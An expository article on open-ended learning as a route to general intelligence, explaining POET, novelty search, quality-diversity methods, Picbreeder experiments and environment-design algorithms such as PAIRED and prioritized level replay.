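# Open-ended learning as a route to general intelligence, compared with training on fixed tasks

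## What open-ended learning is and how it differs from training on fixed tasks

Open-ended learning is a form of machine learning in which a system keeps producing new skills or discoveries, with no final task or score that ends the process. It is usually contrasted with fixed-task training, in which people choose a goal, a data set or a list of tasks beforehand and do not change it in response to the learner. Supporters think open-ended learning is necessary for general intelligence, meaning roughly human-level performance across a wide range of tasks, because nobody can list in advance everything a general agent would need to practise. Others think that one fixed reward, or a sufficiently broad set of given tasks, is enough.

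Researchers have not settled on a definition of open-ended learning. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, counted more than 200 machine-learning papers that used the term in 2022 alone, very few of which included an attempt to define it. Some researchers call learning open-ended because the environment keeps posing new problems, and others because the agent's own curiosity keeps it learning. In robotics, the term usually means a system's ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills without being assigned a specific task, according to *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024). All these uses share the idea that something new keeps appearing, at least to some observer, meaning the person or model that judges what is new.

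### Agents, rewards and tasks

An agent is a system that acts, such as a robot, a chess program, or a language model operating a web browser, and its environment is whatever it acts on. The agent's rule of behaviour is called its policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which the policy picks an action, the environment sends back an observation, the agent updates its internal state, and the policy picks again. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, and learning means changing those weights.

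Training needs a way to determine which changes are improvements. In reinforcement learning, this is the reward, a number that measures how well the agent has just done. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats the reward signal as the definition of the agent's goal. An agent trained this way has no other goal to guide it if the reward measures the wrong thing. "Objective" is a broader term for the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower, such as the total reward over time for a reinforcement learner, or the error in predicting text for a language model in its first phase of training.

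A task consists of an environment, a goal and a way of scoring the attempt. Researchers keep held-out tasks out of training and use them only to test what the agent has learned. Without such a test, it is hard to tell whether the agent has learned a general skill or memorised its training tasks. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, for instance, Samvelyan (2024) trained agents on computer-generated laser-tag arenas and racing tracks, then tested them on human-designed arenas and Formula 1 circuits.

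### Three forms of fixed-task training

The oldest form of training on fixed tasks uses a single game or benchmark, a standard test on which researchers compare their methods. ImageNet, a collection of pictures for programs to classify, appeared in 2009, and by 2015 neural networks had begun to outperform people on it. Algorithms made similar progress on Atari video games after 2013. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes this history as a series of problems that people pose and algorithms then solve. Once scores reach the maximum, training can't improve the algorithm further until someone poses a new problem.

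The second form is prediction on a fixed data set, which is how large language models begin their training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a corpus of 45 trillion tokens, the fragments of words and images that the model processes. Such training covers an enormous range of subjects, but the model does not seek out the text it most needs. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) conclude that breadth and open-endedness are separate dimensions, and that training on ever larger static data sets is unlikely to produce open-endedness by itself.

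After pre-training, developers now usually train the model with reinforcement learning on a large prepared list of tasks. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, describe a task as an instruction plus a grader, which is a program or model that scores the attempt. In a typical coding task, the environment contains a software project with a bug, the model edits the code, and the grader runs tests to check whether the bug is gone. Training then makes successful strategies more likely. A task commonly costs between $200 and $2,000 to build. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), an automated system built 1,827 environments for general agents, in addition to tens of thousands for repairing software.

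In this third form, developers can still change the tasks as the model improves. The model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes, because the training works by comparing better attempts with worse ones. Developers therefore watch the pass rates, and one person Barber and Denain spoke to suggested replacing a task with harder ones once the model passes it about 70 per cent of the time. DeepSeek makes the task list respond more directly to the model. It trains the model to construct tasks, rewarding it for their difficulty and correctness, and turns the model's reported failures into new training environments.

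Even when the list of tasks changes, engineers still decide that the tasks should concern office work and coding, and what makes a task good. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) makes the same point about systems presented as open-ended discovery. They generate their own subgoals, but people supply the problem and the measure of success, and neither changes. The difference between the two kinds of training is therefore better understood as one of degree, and it helps to ask which parts of any given system can change.

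### One walker, two loops

POET, the system that Wang and colleagues built, makes a convenient example because the same simulated walker can go through either kind of training. The walker lives in two dimensions. It has a hull, two legs with a motor at each hip and knee, and 24 sensor readings, ten of them from a rangefinder that detects the ground ahead. A small neural network turns the readings into motor commands. At each time step the walker receives

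reward = 130 × (distance moved forward) − 5 × (change in hull angle) − 0.00035 × (motor torque),

or −100 if it falls, which also ends the attempt. Wang and colleagues call a terrain solved when the walker reaches the far end with a total of at least 230. Both loops improve the walker by the same method, evolution strategies: the computer makes 512 slightly altered copies of the network, runs each of them, and shifts the weights towards the copies that scored well.

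| Step | The walker on one given terrain | The walker in a system that keeps making terrains |
|---|---|---|
| Start | People choose a terrain and supply an untrained walker | People supply flat ground, an untrained walker and a rule for altering terrain |
| Practise | The optimiser raises the walker's score on that terrain | The optimiser raises each walker's score on its own terrain |
| Make tasks | No new tasks | The system alters terrains whose walkers score 200 or more |
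| Filter | No filter | A new terrain enters only if the walker it inherits scores between 50 and 300 there |
| Exchange | No exchange | The system tries walkers on one another's terrains, and a better one takes over |
| Stop | The walker solves the terrain, or the computing budget runs out | The computing budget runs out |

A terrain in POET is a short list of numbers that set the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. The system alters a terrain by changing some of these numbers, for example by widening the gaps by 0.4. Most random changes would be useless for training because the current walkers would either cross the new terrain easily or make no progress on it. The score band from 50 to 300 removes both kinds and leaves terrain near the limit of what the walkers can do. The system favours the remaining candidates that are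 least like earlier terrains. At most 20 terrains are active at once, and new ones replace the oldest. The part of the system that makes and selects terrains is the task generator, and the store of terrains and walkers it builds from is a small archive.

The task generator, rather than the researcher, therefore selects the next task. But people chose the kinds of obstacle and capped their size, and the reward formula never changes. Wang and colleagues, who invented POET, write that for truly open-ended dynamics the environment would have to change, ultimately including the reward function, so POET is only partly open-ended by their standard.

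The loops also differ in what they keep. Training on one terrain needs only the current walker, since anything that scores worse is of no further use. POET keeps many walkers at once, because a walker trained on one terrain can turn out to be better on another. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along without fully standing up. This earned a decent score, and no small change would improve it. At iteration 400 the system made a version of that terrain with low stumps and gave it a copy of the shuffler, which kept stumbling and eventually learned to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175 the system tried this walker on the flat terrain, where it replaced the original. With further training it reached a score of 349, while the original reached 309 with the same amount of computation. The stumps were a stepping stone, meaning something that makes a later result reachable though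 it may not resemble that result. The scores on flat ground gave no indication that training on stumps would help. Such replacements were common, with about half of the roughly 19,000 replacement trials in each run installing a new walker.

Training on a single terrain ends when the walker solves it, but the walker may get stuck first. Wang and colleagues took a terrain with wide gaps that POET had generated and solved, and trained new walkers directly on it in five runs of up to 16,000 optimisation steps. The best scored 17.9. The walkers had learned to stop at the edge of a gap, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. POET has no equivalent point at which it has finished or failed. Its runs lasted up to 25,200 iterations, about ten days on 256 processor cores, and stopped because they had used up their allotted computation. This does not show whether a longer run would have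 produced anything new.

Success is harder to measure in open-ended learning than in training on a fixed task. When the terrain is fixed, anyone can compare two methods by their scores. POET does not set out to solve any particular terrain, so someone has to judge its results afterwards by the variety and difficulty of the terrains it solved. The wide-gap comparison favours POET because Wang and colleagues chose the terrain from those POET had already mastered. They acknowledge that such after-the-fact analysis is often unavoidable for algorithms that have no preconceived target.

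### Related kinds of learning

Four other ideas are often called open-ended learning. Curriculum learning arranges tasks so that an agent can build up to harder ones, and in its standard form, people choose the final target. Continual learning means learning from a stream of data that changes over time, but as Sigaud and colleagues point out, the stream may keep returning to the same few situations without requiring anything new. In self-play, an agent trains against itself or its earlier versions, so the opponent improves while the rules stay the same. Hughes and colleagues therefore class the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended but narrow. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves the process that produces its successors, and it could pursue a single fixed score throughout.

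### Where the idea came from

Open-ended learning is modeled on biological evolution. A conventional learning program stops once it has solved its problem or failed, whereas evolution has run for billions of years and still produces new forms, human intelligence among them. The idea of applying this to machines is older than modern machine learning. Sigaud and colleagues trace it to a 1969 paper by Reader, who argued that the range of tasks a human mind can master has no end. If so, comparing performances could never prove a machine equal to a person, because the comparison would never finish.

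Researchers in artificial life, who try to reproduce lifelike processes in software, were the first to build such systems in earnest. The best-known early example is Tierra, which Ray (1991) described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*. In a block of computer memory with room for 60,000 instructions, Ray placed a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself. The copies varied through occasional errors and competed for memory and processor time. Ray wrote no scoring function because, he argued, organisms under artificial selection "are not free to invent their own fitness functions", so the designer's imagination limits what can evolve. Selection came only from the fact that programs that copied themselves quickly left more descendants. Parasites emerged, then programs immune to them, then parasites of the parasites. The University of Delaware's Messenger reported that the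 smallest descendant needed only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Even without a scoring function, however, Tierra and its successors eventually levelled off.

Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) start from that disappointment in *Open-endedness*, an essay that called the problem a grand challenge almost nobody had heard of. They wrote that even algorithms that reward novelty for its own sake stop producing anything interesting within days, because the domain holds only so many possibilities. A maze, for example, has a limited number of places to go. They proposed that a system should generate new problems along with new solutions, as trees did when they solved the problem of survival and also created an opportunity for giraffes. POET, which Stanley and Lehman also worked on, put this into practice two years later. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended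 AI* (2020) records that questions from artificial life had by then begun to influence machine learning more widely. Meanwhile, a separate line of work in robotics had started from child development, looking for internal motives that would keep a robot learning after its designers left it alone.

Stanley and colleagues also suggested that open-endedness could be a path to general intelligence, perhaps the only one, since evolution "designed our intellects the first time". Evolution shows that an open-ended process can produce general intelligence when it runs across a whole planet for several billion years. It does not show whether other processes could do the same, or whether a feasible amount of computation would be enough.

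Researchers have drawn five conclusions from this background. Some hold that fixed objectives hinder discovery because they discard the stepping stones to it. Some want to give agents an endless supply of tasks, and others want agents to set their own goals. A more recent group uses language models to guide an open-ended search towards what people would find interesting. A fifth group disagrees with all of these and would keep the objective fixed, relying on a rich environment or a very broad range of tasks to produce general ability. These groups disagree on four questions: whether open-ended training makes agents more general, whether it continues or levels off, how to measure progress without a fixed test, and whether people can steer and oversee a system whose next task they did not choose.

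## The case that fixed objectives stand in the way of discovery

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who later worked on POET, have argued since 2008 that pursuing an objective can stop a search from ever reaching it. Both come from evolutionary computation, a branch of machine learning in which a program keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly copies the better ones, normally those closer to the goal, with small random changes. This works if the steps that lead to the goal also look closer to it. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that for an ambitious goal they often don't. A program that rewards resemblance to the goal then discards the steps it needs, and nobody can list those steps in advance so that it could reward them instead. Lehman and Stanley conclude that people must be willing to abandon their highest goals in order to achieve them.

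Their everyday example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips the fingers when one pulls them apart. To get free, one must first push the fingers together, which looks like getting more stuck.

### Deception in a maze

Researchers call an objective deceptive when following it leads a search away from the solution. For example, a robot in a walled maze might be scored on how close it is to the exit when time runs out. One corridor leads from the start towards the exit but ends at a wall just short of it. The correct route starts in the opposite direction. A robot in the dead end gets a high score, while a robot that has found the first half of the correct route scores worse than one that never moved. A search program that copies the highest-scoring robots with small changes therefore copies the ones in the dead end, and no small change to them raises the score.

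These robots really are close to the exit, so measuring the distance more precisely would not help. The score could instead measure distance along the correct route, but only someone who had already solved the maze could calculate that. Lehman and Stanley make the same complaint about the usual remedy of training on a series of easier tasks that build up to the hard one, because whoever designs the series has to know the stepping stones beforehand. Other remedies keep the population varied or add objectives, but they still guide the search with a score that may be misleading.

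### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, which they first set out in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), is novelty search. It leaves the goal out of the scoring and rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. In the maze it goes like this:

1. People choose how to describe a behaviour. Here it is the point where the robot ends up.
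2. The program runs every robot in the population and records its end point.
3. It gives each robot a novelty score, the mean distance from its end point to the k nearest others in the archive and the current population.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the end point goes into the archive for good.
5. The program copies the robots with the highest novelty scores, makes small random changes, and returns to step 2.

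A separate check stops the run once a robot reaches the exit. In symbols, the score of an end point x is

novelty(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ is the nearest recorded end point, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. People set k by experiment.

Suppose the exit is at (0, 10) and k is 2. The archive holds four end points: (0, 8) and (2, 8) in the dead end, and (4, 5) and (5, 6) near the start. The table leaves out the rest of the current population to keep the sums short.

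| Robot's end point | Distance from exit | Two nearest archived points | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 8), in the dead end | 2.2 | Both 1 away | 1 |
| (8, 2), on the correct route | 11.3 | Both 5 away | 5 |
| (8, 2) again, once it is in the archive | 11.3 | 0 and 5 away | 2.5 |

A search for closeness to the exit would copy the robot in the dead end, and novelty search copies the one on the correct route. The last row explains why the search keeps moving. Stopping at (8, 2) earns much less the second time, so later robots do better by going somewhere else, including further along the route. (Lehman and Stanley squared the distances in their maze, which changes these scores but not their order.)

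Lehman and Stanley argue that such a search would not wander forever, because the task itself limits what can happen. A robot cannot pass through walls, and many different networks take it to the same spot. They also used an evolutionary method called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which starts with very small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections, so simple behaviours tend to come before complicated ones.

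### The maze and walking experiments

Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of scoring the same maze-navigating robots: by closeness to the exit, by novelty, and by a random number. Each robot had six rangefinders and four sensors indicating the rough direction of the exit. The researchers ran each method 40 times in each of two mazes, with up to 250,000 attempts per run.

On the easier maze, novelty search and scoring by closeness to the exit both succeeded in every run, but novelty search needed about 18,000 attempts on average, compared with about 56,000 for closeness scoring. Random scoring succeeded in 21 runs. On the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and closeness scoring in three (a later passage in the paper says four). Random scoring succeeded in four, so closeness to the exit was no more useful there than a random number.

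The researchers designed the harder maze to be deceptive, so it shows that deception can be severe but not how common it is. Their second experiment is better evidence of that, because walking on two legs is a standard problem in the field. The simulated walker had six movable joint angles, and its network received only two signals, which indicated whether each foot was touching the ground. One set of runs rewarded distance travelled in 15 seconds. The other rewarded novelty, judged by the walker's position at each second. No threshold defined success, so the two methods were compared by distance. Over 50 runs of each, novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 for the search that rewarded distance. The best walkers covered 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively. More than 40 per cent of the distance-driven runs settled on a gait of fewer than four steps,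 a dead end much like the one in the maze. Novelty search still had an advantage, but it was much smaller than in the maze.

Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better. It does not reward refining a solution once one is found. They cite a replication by Mouret (2009) in which novelty alone solved the maze fastest, but novelty combined with the objective gave more exact solutions. In *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task*, a student project, objective-based search beat novelty search in every experiment, although the author called the findings inconclusive.

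### When there are too many ways to be new

Novelty search's success in the hard maze depended heavily on the walls. Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, so that robots could drive off into empty space and end somewhere new each time without learning anything about corridors. Novelty search then succeeded in five of 100 runs, and searching for the exit succeeded in two. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) makes the general objection that in a large space of behaviours, novelty search can spend most of its effort on regions that will never lead to anything promising. The result in the opened maze confirms this. Searching for the exit did no better, but that is not a reason to prefer novelty search.

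A more useful reply is to bring quality back into the search without ranking all solutions on one scale. Methods that do this are called quality diversity methods. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) describes the procedure. People choose a few features that distinguish solutions and divide the range of each feature into intervals, producing a grid in which each cell can hold one solution. The program picks an occupied cell at random, copies its solution with a small change, tests the copy, and finds the cell that matches the copy's features. It stores the copy in that cell if the cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the solution already there.

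For a walking robot, the features could be stride length and the share of time spent off the ground, with speed as the score. A slow hopper would then survive as long as no other hopper with a similar stride was faster, even if many runners were. An altered copy of the hopper might later prove to be a good runner and move into a different cell. The filled grid is an archive of the best solution of each kind. *Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity* (2024) describes the usual measure of success, the QD-score, which rises both when more cells are filled and when the solutions in them improve.

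MAP-Elites gives up much of the original position, because it still uses an objective to decide which solution survives within each cell. It keeps the idea that a solution should not have to beat every other solution to remain available as a stepping stone. How much this gains over other methods is less certain. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?* (2023) points out that most studies compare quality diversity with single-objective search, and few compare it with methods that pursue several objectives at once. Quality diversity could outperform single-objective search and still do no better than a search with several well-chosen objectives.

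### Does the choice of behaviour smuggle in a goal?

Both methods need people to decide which differences count. In their maze experiment, Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its final position, which also determines whether it has solved the maze. A critic can fairly say that this description reintroduces the goal.

Some of their further tests on the walled maze address this. They recorded 200 positions along each robot's path instead of one, which made the space of behaviours enormous, and found no significant loss of performance. They also tried a much cruder description, dividing the maze into squares and treating all end points in the same square as identical. Even with a four-by-four grid, the worst case, novelty search needed only about three times as many attempts as with the original description. But when they described each robot by its closeness to the exit, novelty search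 succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs. Under that description, a robot in the dead end counts as identical to one equally far from the exit on the other side of the maze, so the search can miss the stepping stones.

The description therefore does not have to be exact, but it does have to distinguish between the places that matter. Choosing it requires knowledge of the task, but it gives the search less information than an objective would, because it does not indicate which end point is right. The relevant differences are easy to guess for a maze or a walking robot. Lehman and Stanley accept that they may be hard to define elsewhere, and say that novelty search may not suit pattern classification at all.

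### Picbreeder and the images nobody could aim for

Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures, is the main example of a search in which no one had to define novelty or quality. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) present it in *Picbreeder* as an experiment in collaborative evolution. A visitor saw 15 images, picked one or more that appealed, and received a new set of altered offspring. After some rounds the visitor could publish the result, and anyone else could continue breeding from it. Stanley's slides, *The Picbreeder Experiment*, report almost 10,000 images and more than 1,000 users after seven years.

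Each image comes from its own small neural network, which takes a point's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputs that point's brightness or colour. Running the network for every point draws the picture. Images started as simple patterns and could grow more intricate as NEAT altered the networks between rounds. The site's most famous image, a skull, took 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the people who chose them were not trying to make a skull.

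Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested what happens when a search has a specific image as its goal. They set each of six Picbreeder images as the target for Picbreeder's algorithm, with a computer instead of users choosing the parents. The score measured how closely an image matched the target in the brightness of each pixel and the change between neighbouring pixels. They made 20 runs per image, each with up to 30,000 generations and a population of 150 instead of Picbreeder's 15.

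| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Connections in the original network | Connections in the new networks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | 12 | None succeeded |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | 75 | None succeeded |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | 57 | None succeeded |

The algorithm could produce these images, since it had already done so. Woolley and Stanley argue that scoring likeness more accurately would have made the problem worse, because the ancestors of the eye looked nothing like an eye for about seven generations, and a stricter comparison would have eliminated them sooner. The successful networks were also larger than they needed to be, which Woolley and Stanley attribute to the score rewarding changes that patch the picture one piece at a time.

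Like the wide-gap test of POET, though, the comparison favours the open-ended system, because Woolley and Stanley chose targets that Picbreeder's users had already reached, while their own runs had to produce one particular image. They concede that a person trying to breed the skull again from scratch would find it virtually impossible, and that users who arrived with a target in mind were often frustrated. They conclude that such a system deserves credit for producing interesting things in general, not for repeating any one of them. The experiment is good evidence that aiming at the skull was a poor way to get it, but it does not show that a search without an aim would find a skull if someone needed one.

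Not every method with a fixed target fails. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, can copy the skull almost perfectly. It calculates how each weight should change to reduce the error, whereas evolution has to try changes at random. A much-discussed 2025 paper examined the separate question of whether gradient descent arrives at the same kind of network.

### The same skull from two different networks

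In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), including Lehman and Stanley, compared the original skull network with a copy. They rewrote the original as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. Then they gave this layout random weights and used gradient descent to train it on the correct colour of every pixel. Using this layout made training considerably easier. When they tried the irregular layouts taken directly from Picbreeder, gradient descent failed to reproduce the image.

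The two skulls look the same. Kumar and colleagues drew each neuron's activity across the image as a separate picture to see how each network builds its skull. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show an irregular patchwork, and the symmetry appears only in the final output.

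Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time in each network. In the Picbreeder network, changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, and the image was still a skull. Similar changes to the trained network smeared and broke the picture. They call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one idea, such as the shape of half a face, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which the network stores each idea once and can vary it separately. The paper prints only a selection of these tests, but Kumar and colleagues released all of them.

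If large models have the same flaw, they could give correct answers and still be bad at learning new things or applying ideas to unfamiliar cases. The evidence for this in language models is indirect. Kumar and colleagues note that GPT-3, from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had no single procedure for adding. GPT-4 got both right. More training may have combined separate procedures into one, or it may only have taught the model to handle more cases. We can't tell which from the answers alone.

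Kumar and colleagues explain the skull by the order in which its features were discovered. Its ancestors became symmetric first, then acquired something like a face, and then turned into a skull, so each new feature built on the earlier ones. Gradient descent trained the other network directly on the finished image. But the two networks also differ in that NEAT grew the skull network from a small one, and people chose its ancestors. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the lack of an objective matters more than NEAT, because NEAT produced bloated networks when Woolley and Stanley gave it a target. Kumar's group explicitly does not claim that Picbreeder's process is superior to ordinary training.

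Later work has weakened the link between orderly networks and open-ended search. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), again including Lehman and Stanley, kept gradient descent and the fixed target, the Picbreeder butterfly, but added a penalty to the objective. The penalty is the error a small helper network makes when it compresses and then reconstructs the activity of the main network's neurons. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the penalty favours them. The resulting networks had visibly more symmetric neurons, though not from every random starting point. In a separate test, a small language-model-style network learned division in modular arithmetic. With the best version of the penalty, it typically reached 99 per cent accuracy on held-out problems after 8,000 training steps, compared with 98,000 without a penalty.

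*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can also find networks with reusable parts when their depth and number of connections fall within a narrow range. A fixed objective therefore does not rule out good internal structure. The 2025 result shows only that plain gradient descent on a single target did not produce such structure in the cases Kumar and colleagues examined. Open-ended search still contributed, since Sheppard and colleagues designed their penalty after seeing how regular the Picbreeder networks were.

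### How much was human taste?

Picbreeder had no overall objective, but its users did not choose images at random. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that people like symmetry and other regular patterns, so the users' choices may have produced the order in the finished networks. On this view, Picbreeder replaced a crude measure of progress with human judgement, which is far better at noticing a promising image.

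*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this in which AI models that can interpret images replaced the users on a rebuilt version of the site. Like the users, the models chose, bred and published images with no target. In the standard set-up, each run produced 2,000 published images, many of them minor variations on the same few forms. On a measure of how widely an archive's images differ in appearance, the models scored 0.614, almost the same as random choices at 0.612, while the human archive scored 0.681. Giving the models 1,000 different personalities raised their score to 0.665 and made their images slightly more varied in meaning than people's, but 10 to 20 per cent of the images were then noisy patterns that nobody could interpret.

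Removing the objective is therefore not enough, because something still has to recognise a stepping stone when it appears. In Picbreeder, people did that better than the models that replaced them. But the same people did badly when they started with a particular picture in mind, so taste alone does not explain their success. Human judgement seems to have helped most when people were free to change direction, which still supports Stanley and Lehman's argument.

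The experiments support the criticism of fixed objectives more strongly than the larger hope for open-ended search. Resemblance to a goal can be a bad guide to the steps that lead there, and keeping varied solutions can get a search past dead ends. The experiments do not establish that the problem grows with the ambition of the goal. Even among the six Picbreeder targets, the warp had evolved in five generations, with a smaller network than the eye, yet no run recovered it. General intelligence also poses a difficulty that the skull did not, because its supporters want one particular outcome, while the case for Picbreeder rests on being content with whatever interesting thing turns up.

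## The case for a supply of tasks that never runs out

Other researchers accept that an agent can get stuck on a fixed problem, but they think it can still pursue an ordinary score within each task if the tasks keep changing to stay just beyond its current ability. Supporters of this approach include Michael Dennis and Tim Rocktäschel, who helped develop the main methods, and DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team, which trained agents in XLand, a huge generated collection of games.

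Developers usually know what can vary in a task but not which variations matter. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that picks objects out of a warehouse bin. A developer can easily program a simulator to allow objects anywhere, including on top of one another. Listing every awkward arrangement is much harder, and the arrangements worth practising change as the robot improves. A program that chose the arrangements would also address Lehman and Stanley's complaint about ordinary curricula, because nobody would have to know the stepping stones in advance.

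### POET and the minimal criterion

The simplest way to match tasks to an agent is a pass mark, which researchers call a minimal criterion. Brant and Stanley used one in 2017 to evolve mazes alongside neural networks that navigate them. A maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it, and a network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze. The mazes became more varied and complex. But as Wang and colleagues point out, the rule discards a maze that is slightly too hard for every current network, even if a network could solve it after a little practice.

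POET, their walker system, therefore uses a looser filter and adds training. It makes 512 candidate terrains at a time, and a terrain qualifies if the walker it inherits scores between 50 and 300 on it. The walker doesn't have to solve the terrain at once, because it will keep practising there.

Besides the wide gaps, Wang and colleagues tried direct training on four other terrains that POET had solved, and it failed on all of them. The best scores ranged from 13.6 on tall stumps to 39.6 on rough ground, far below the 230 needed. They then tried a gradual curriculum in which a walker started on flat ground, and whenever it scored 200, each obstacle either stayed the same or grew by one step towards a target terrain. They took 18 targets from POET's runs and made five attempts at each. The curriculum often reached the easiest class of target but fell short of the two harder classes.

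That comparison favors POET more than it appears to. Each attempt had as much computation as POET had spent on the target and its direct ancestors, which leaves out the computation spent on POET's other branches, even though there was no way to know beforehand which branch would succeed. Comparing POET with and without the exchange of walkers between terrains gives clearer evidence, because both versions generate their own terrains. In three runs without exchanges, POET solved no terrain in the hardest class, while the full system did so in every run. Matching the difficulty to the walker was not enough to solve these terrains, and POET also needed to exchange walkers between several lines of training.

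### PAIRED and the use of regret

POET's limits of 50 and 300 suit one walker and one reward formula, so anyone who applied the method to mazes or robot arms would have to find new limits by hand. Dennis and colleagues looked for a rule that doesn't need this tuning. They named the general problem unsupervised environment design, in which people supply an environment with some features left open, such as the position of the walls in a maze, and a program sets them to suit the agent's current ability.

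Filling them in at random rarely produces a maze, because scattered blocks seldom line up into corridors. Rewarding the task generator whenever the agent fails has the opposite fault, since the surest way to make an agent fail is to wall off the goal. Dennis and colleagues instead reward the generator for regret, the gap between the best score possible on a task and the score the agent gets. Nobody knows the best possible score on a newly made maze, so their algorithm, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), estimates it with a second agent. The agent they want to train is the protagonist and the second agent is the antagonist:

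regret ≈ antagonist's score − protagonist's score.

In each round the generator places the start, the goal and then the walls, one at a time. The protagonist and the antagonist each try the maze several times, and the program subtracts the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best. Reinforcement learning then trains the generator and the antagonist to widen this gap, and the protagonist to narrow it.

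Suppose an agent scores 1 minus 0.01 for each step it takes to reach the goal, and 0 if it never reaches it.

| Maze | Protagonist | Antagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible: walls surround the goal | Fails: 0 | Fails: 0 | 0 |
| Easy: the goal is across an open room | 12 steps: 0.88 | 10 steps: 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Just out of reach: the route goes round a long wall | Fails: 0 | 30 steps: 0.70 | 0.70 |

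The generator gets the most reward from the third maze. It gets none from the impossible maze, because the antagonist fails there too, and almost none from the easy maze, because both agents solve it. If its reward depended only on the protagonist failing, the generator would get as much from the impossible maze as from the third.

The penalty for each step also keeps the difficulty from rising too quickly. If the antagonist needed 80 steps to solve a much harder maze, the regret would be only 0.20, so the generator does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. Once the protagonist learns the way round the wall, the gap closes and the generator has to make a harder maze. But the estimate depends on the antagonist doing better than the protagonist. If both agents fail a maze that has a solution, the estimated regret is zero even though the true regret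 is high.

Dennis and colleagues proved that if this contest settles into a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret. If some policy can solve every solvable maze, and reaching the goal counts for more than reaching it quickly, the protagonist at equilibrium will solve them all. But training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

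PAIRED did better than the alternatives, though its success rates were still low. On a labyrinth designed by people, its agents reached the goal in 40 per cent of attempts, compared with 10 per cent for agents trained against a purely adversarial generator and none for those trained on random layouts. On a second human-designed maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18 per cent of attempts and the others never did. PAIRED's agents had not seen either maze before, and nobody had specified that the generator should build mazes.

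### Replaying and editing useful levels

PAIRED's generator is hard to train because it learns by trial and error while both agents are changing. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found that in simulated car racing it often produced simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) had already introduced an alternative, prioritized level replay, which needs no trained generator. A random process makes the levels (particular mazes, tracks or game maps), and the program chooses which ones to repeat.

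The choice relies on a prediction that many reinforcement learners make anyway, of how much reward is still to come. A level gets a high score if the agent's predictions there were badly wrong. On an impossible level the agent learns to expect failure, and on an easy one it learns to expect success, so neither scores highly. Predictions go wrong most on levels that the agent solves only some of the time. The program then sets the odds of replaying each level:

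chance of replay = (1 − ρ) × (share based on score) + ρ × (share based on time since last played).

In the simplest version, the first share depends on the level's rank. With three levels in store, the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which divide this share into 55, 27 and 18 per cent. The second share brings back levels that the agent has not played for a long time, because the agent has changed since they were scored. People set ρ, the balance between the two shares. On Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with generated levels, the method significantly improved performance on unseen levels in ten games.

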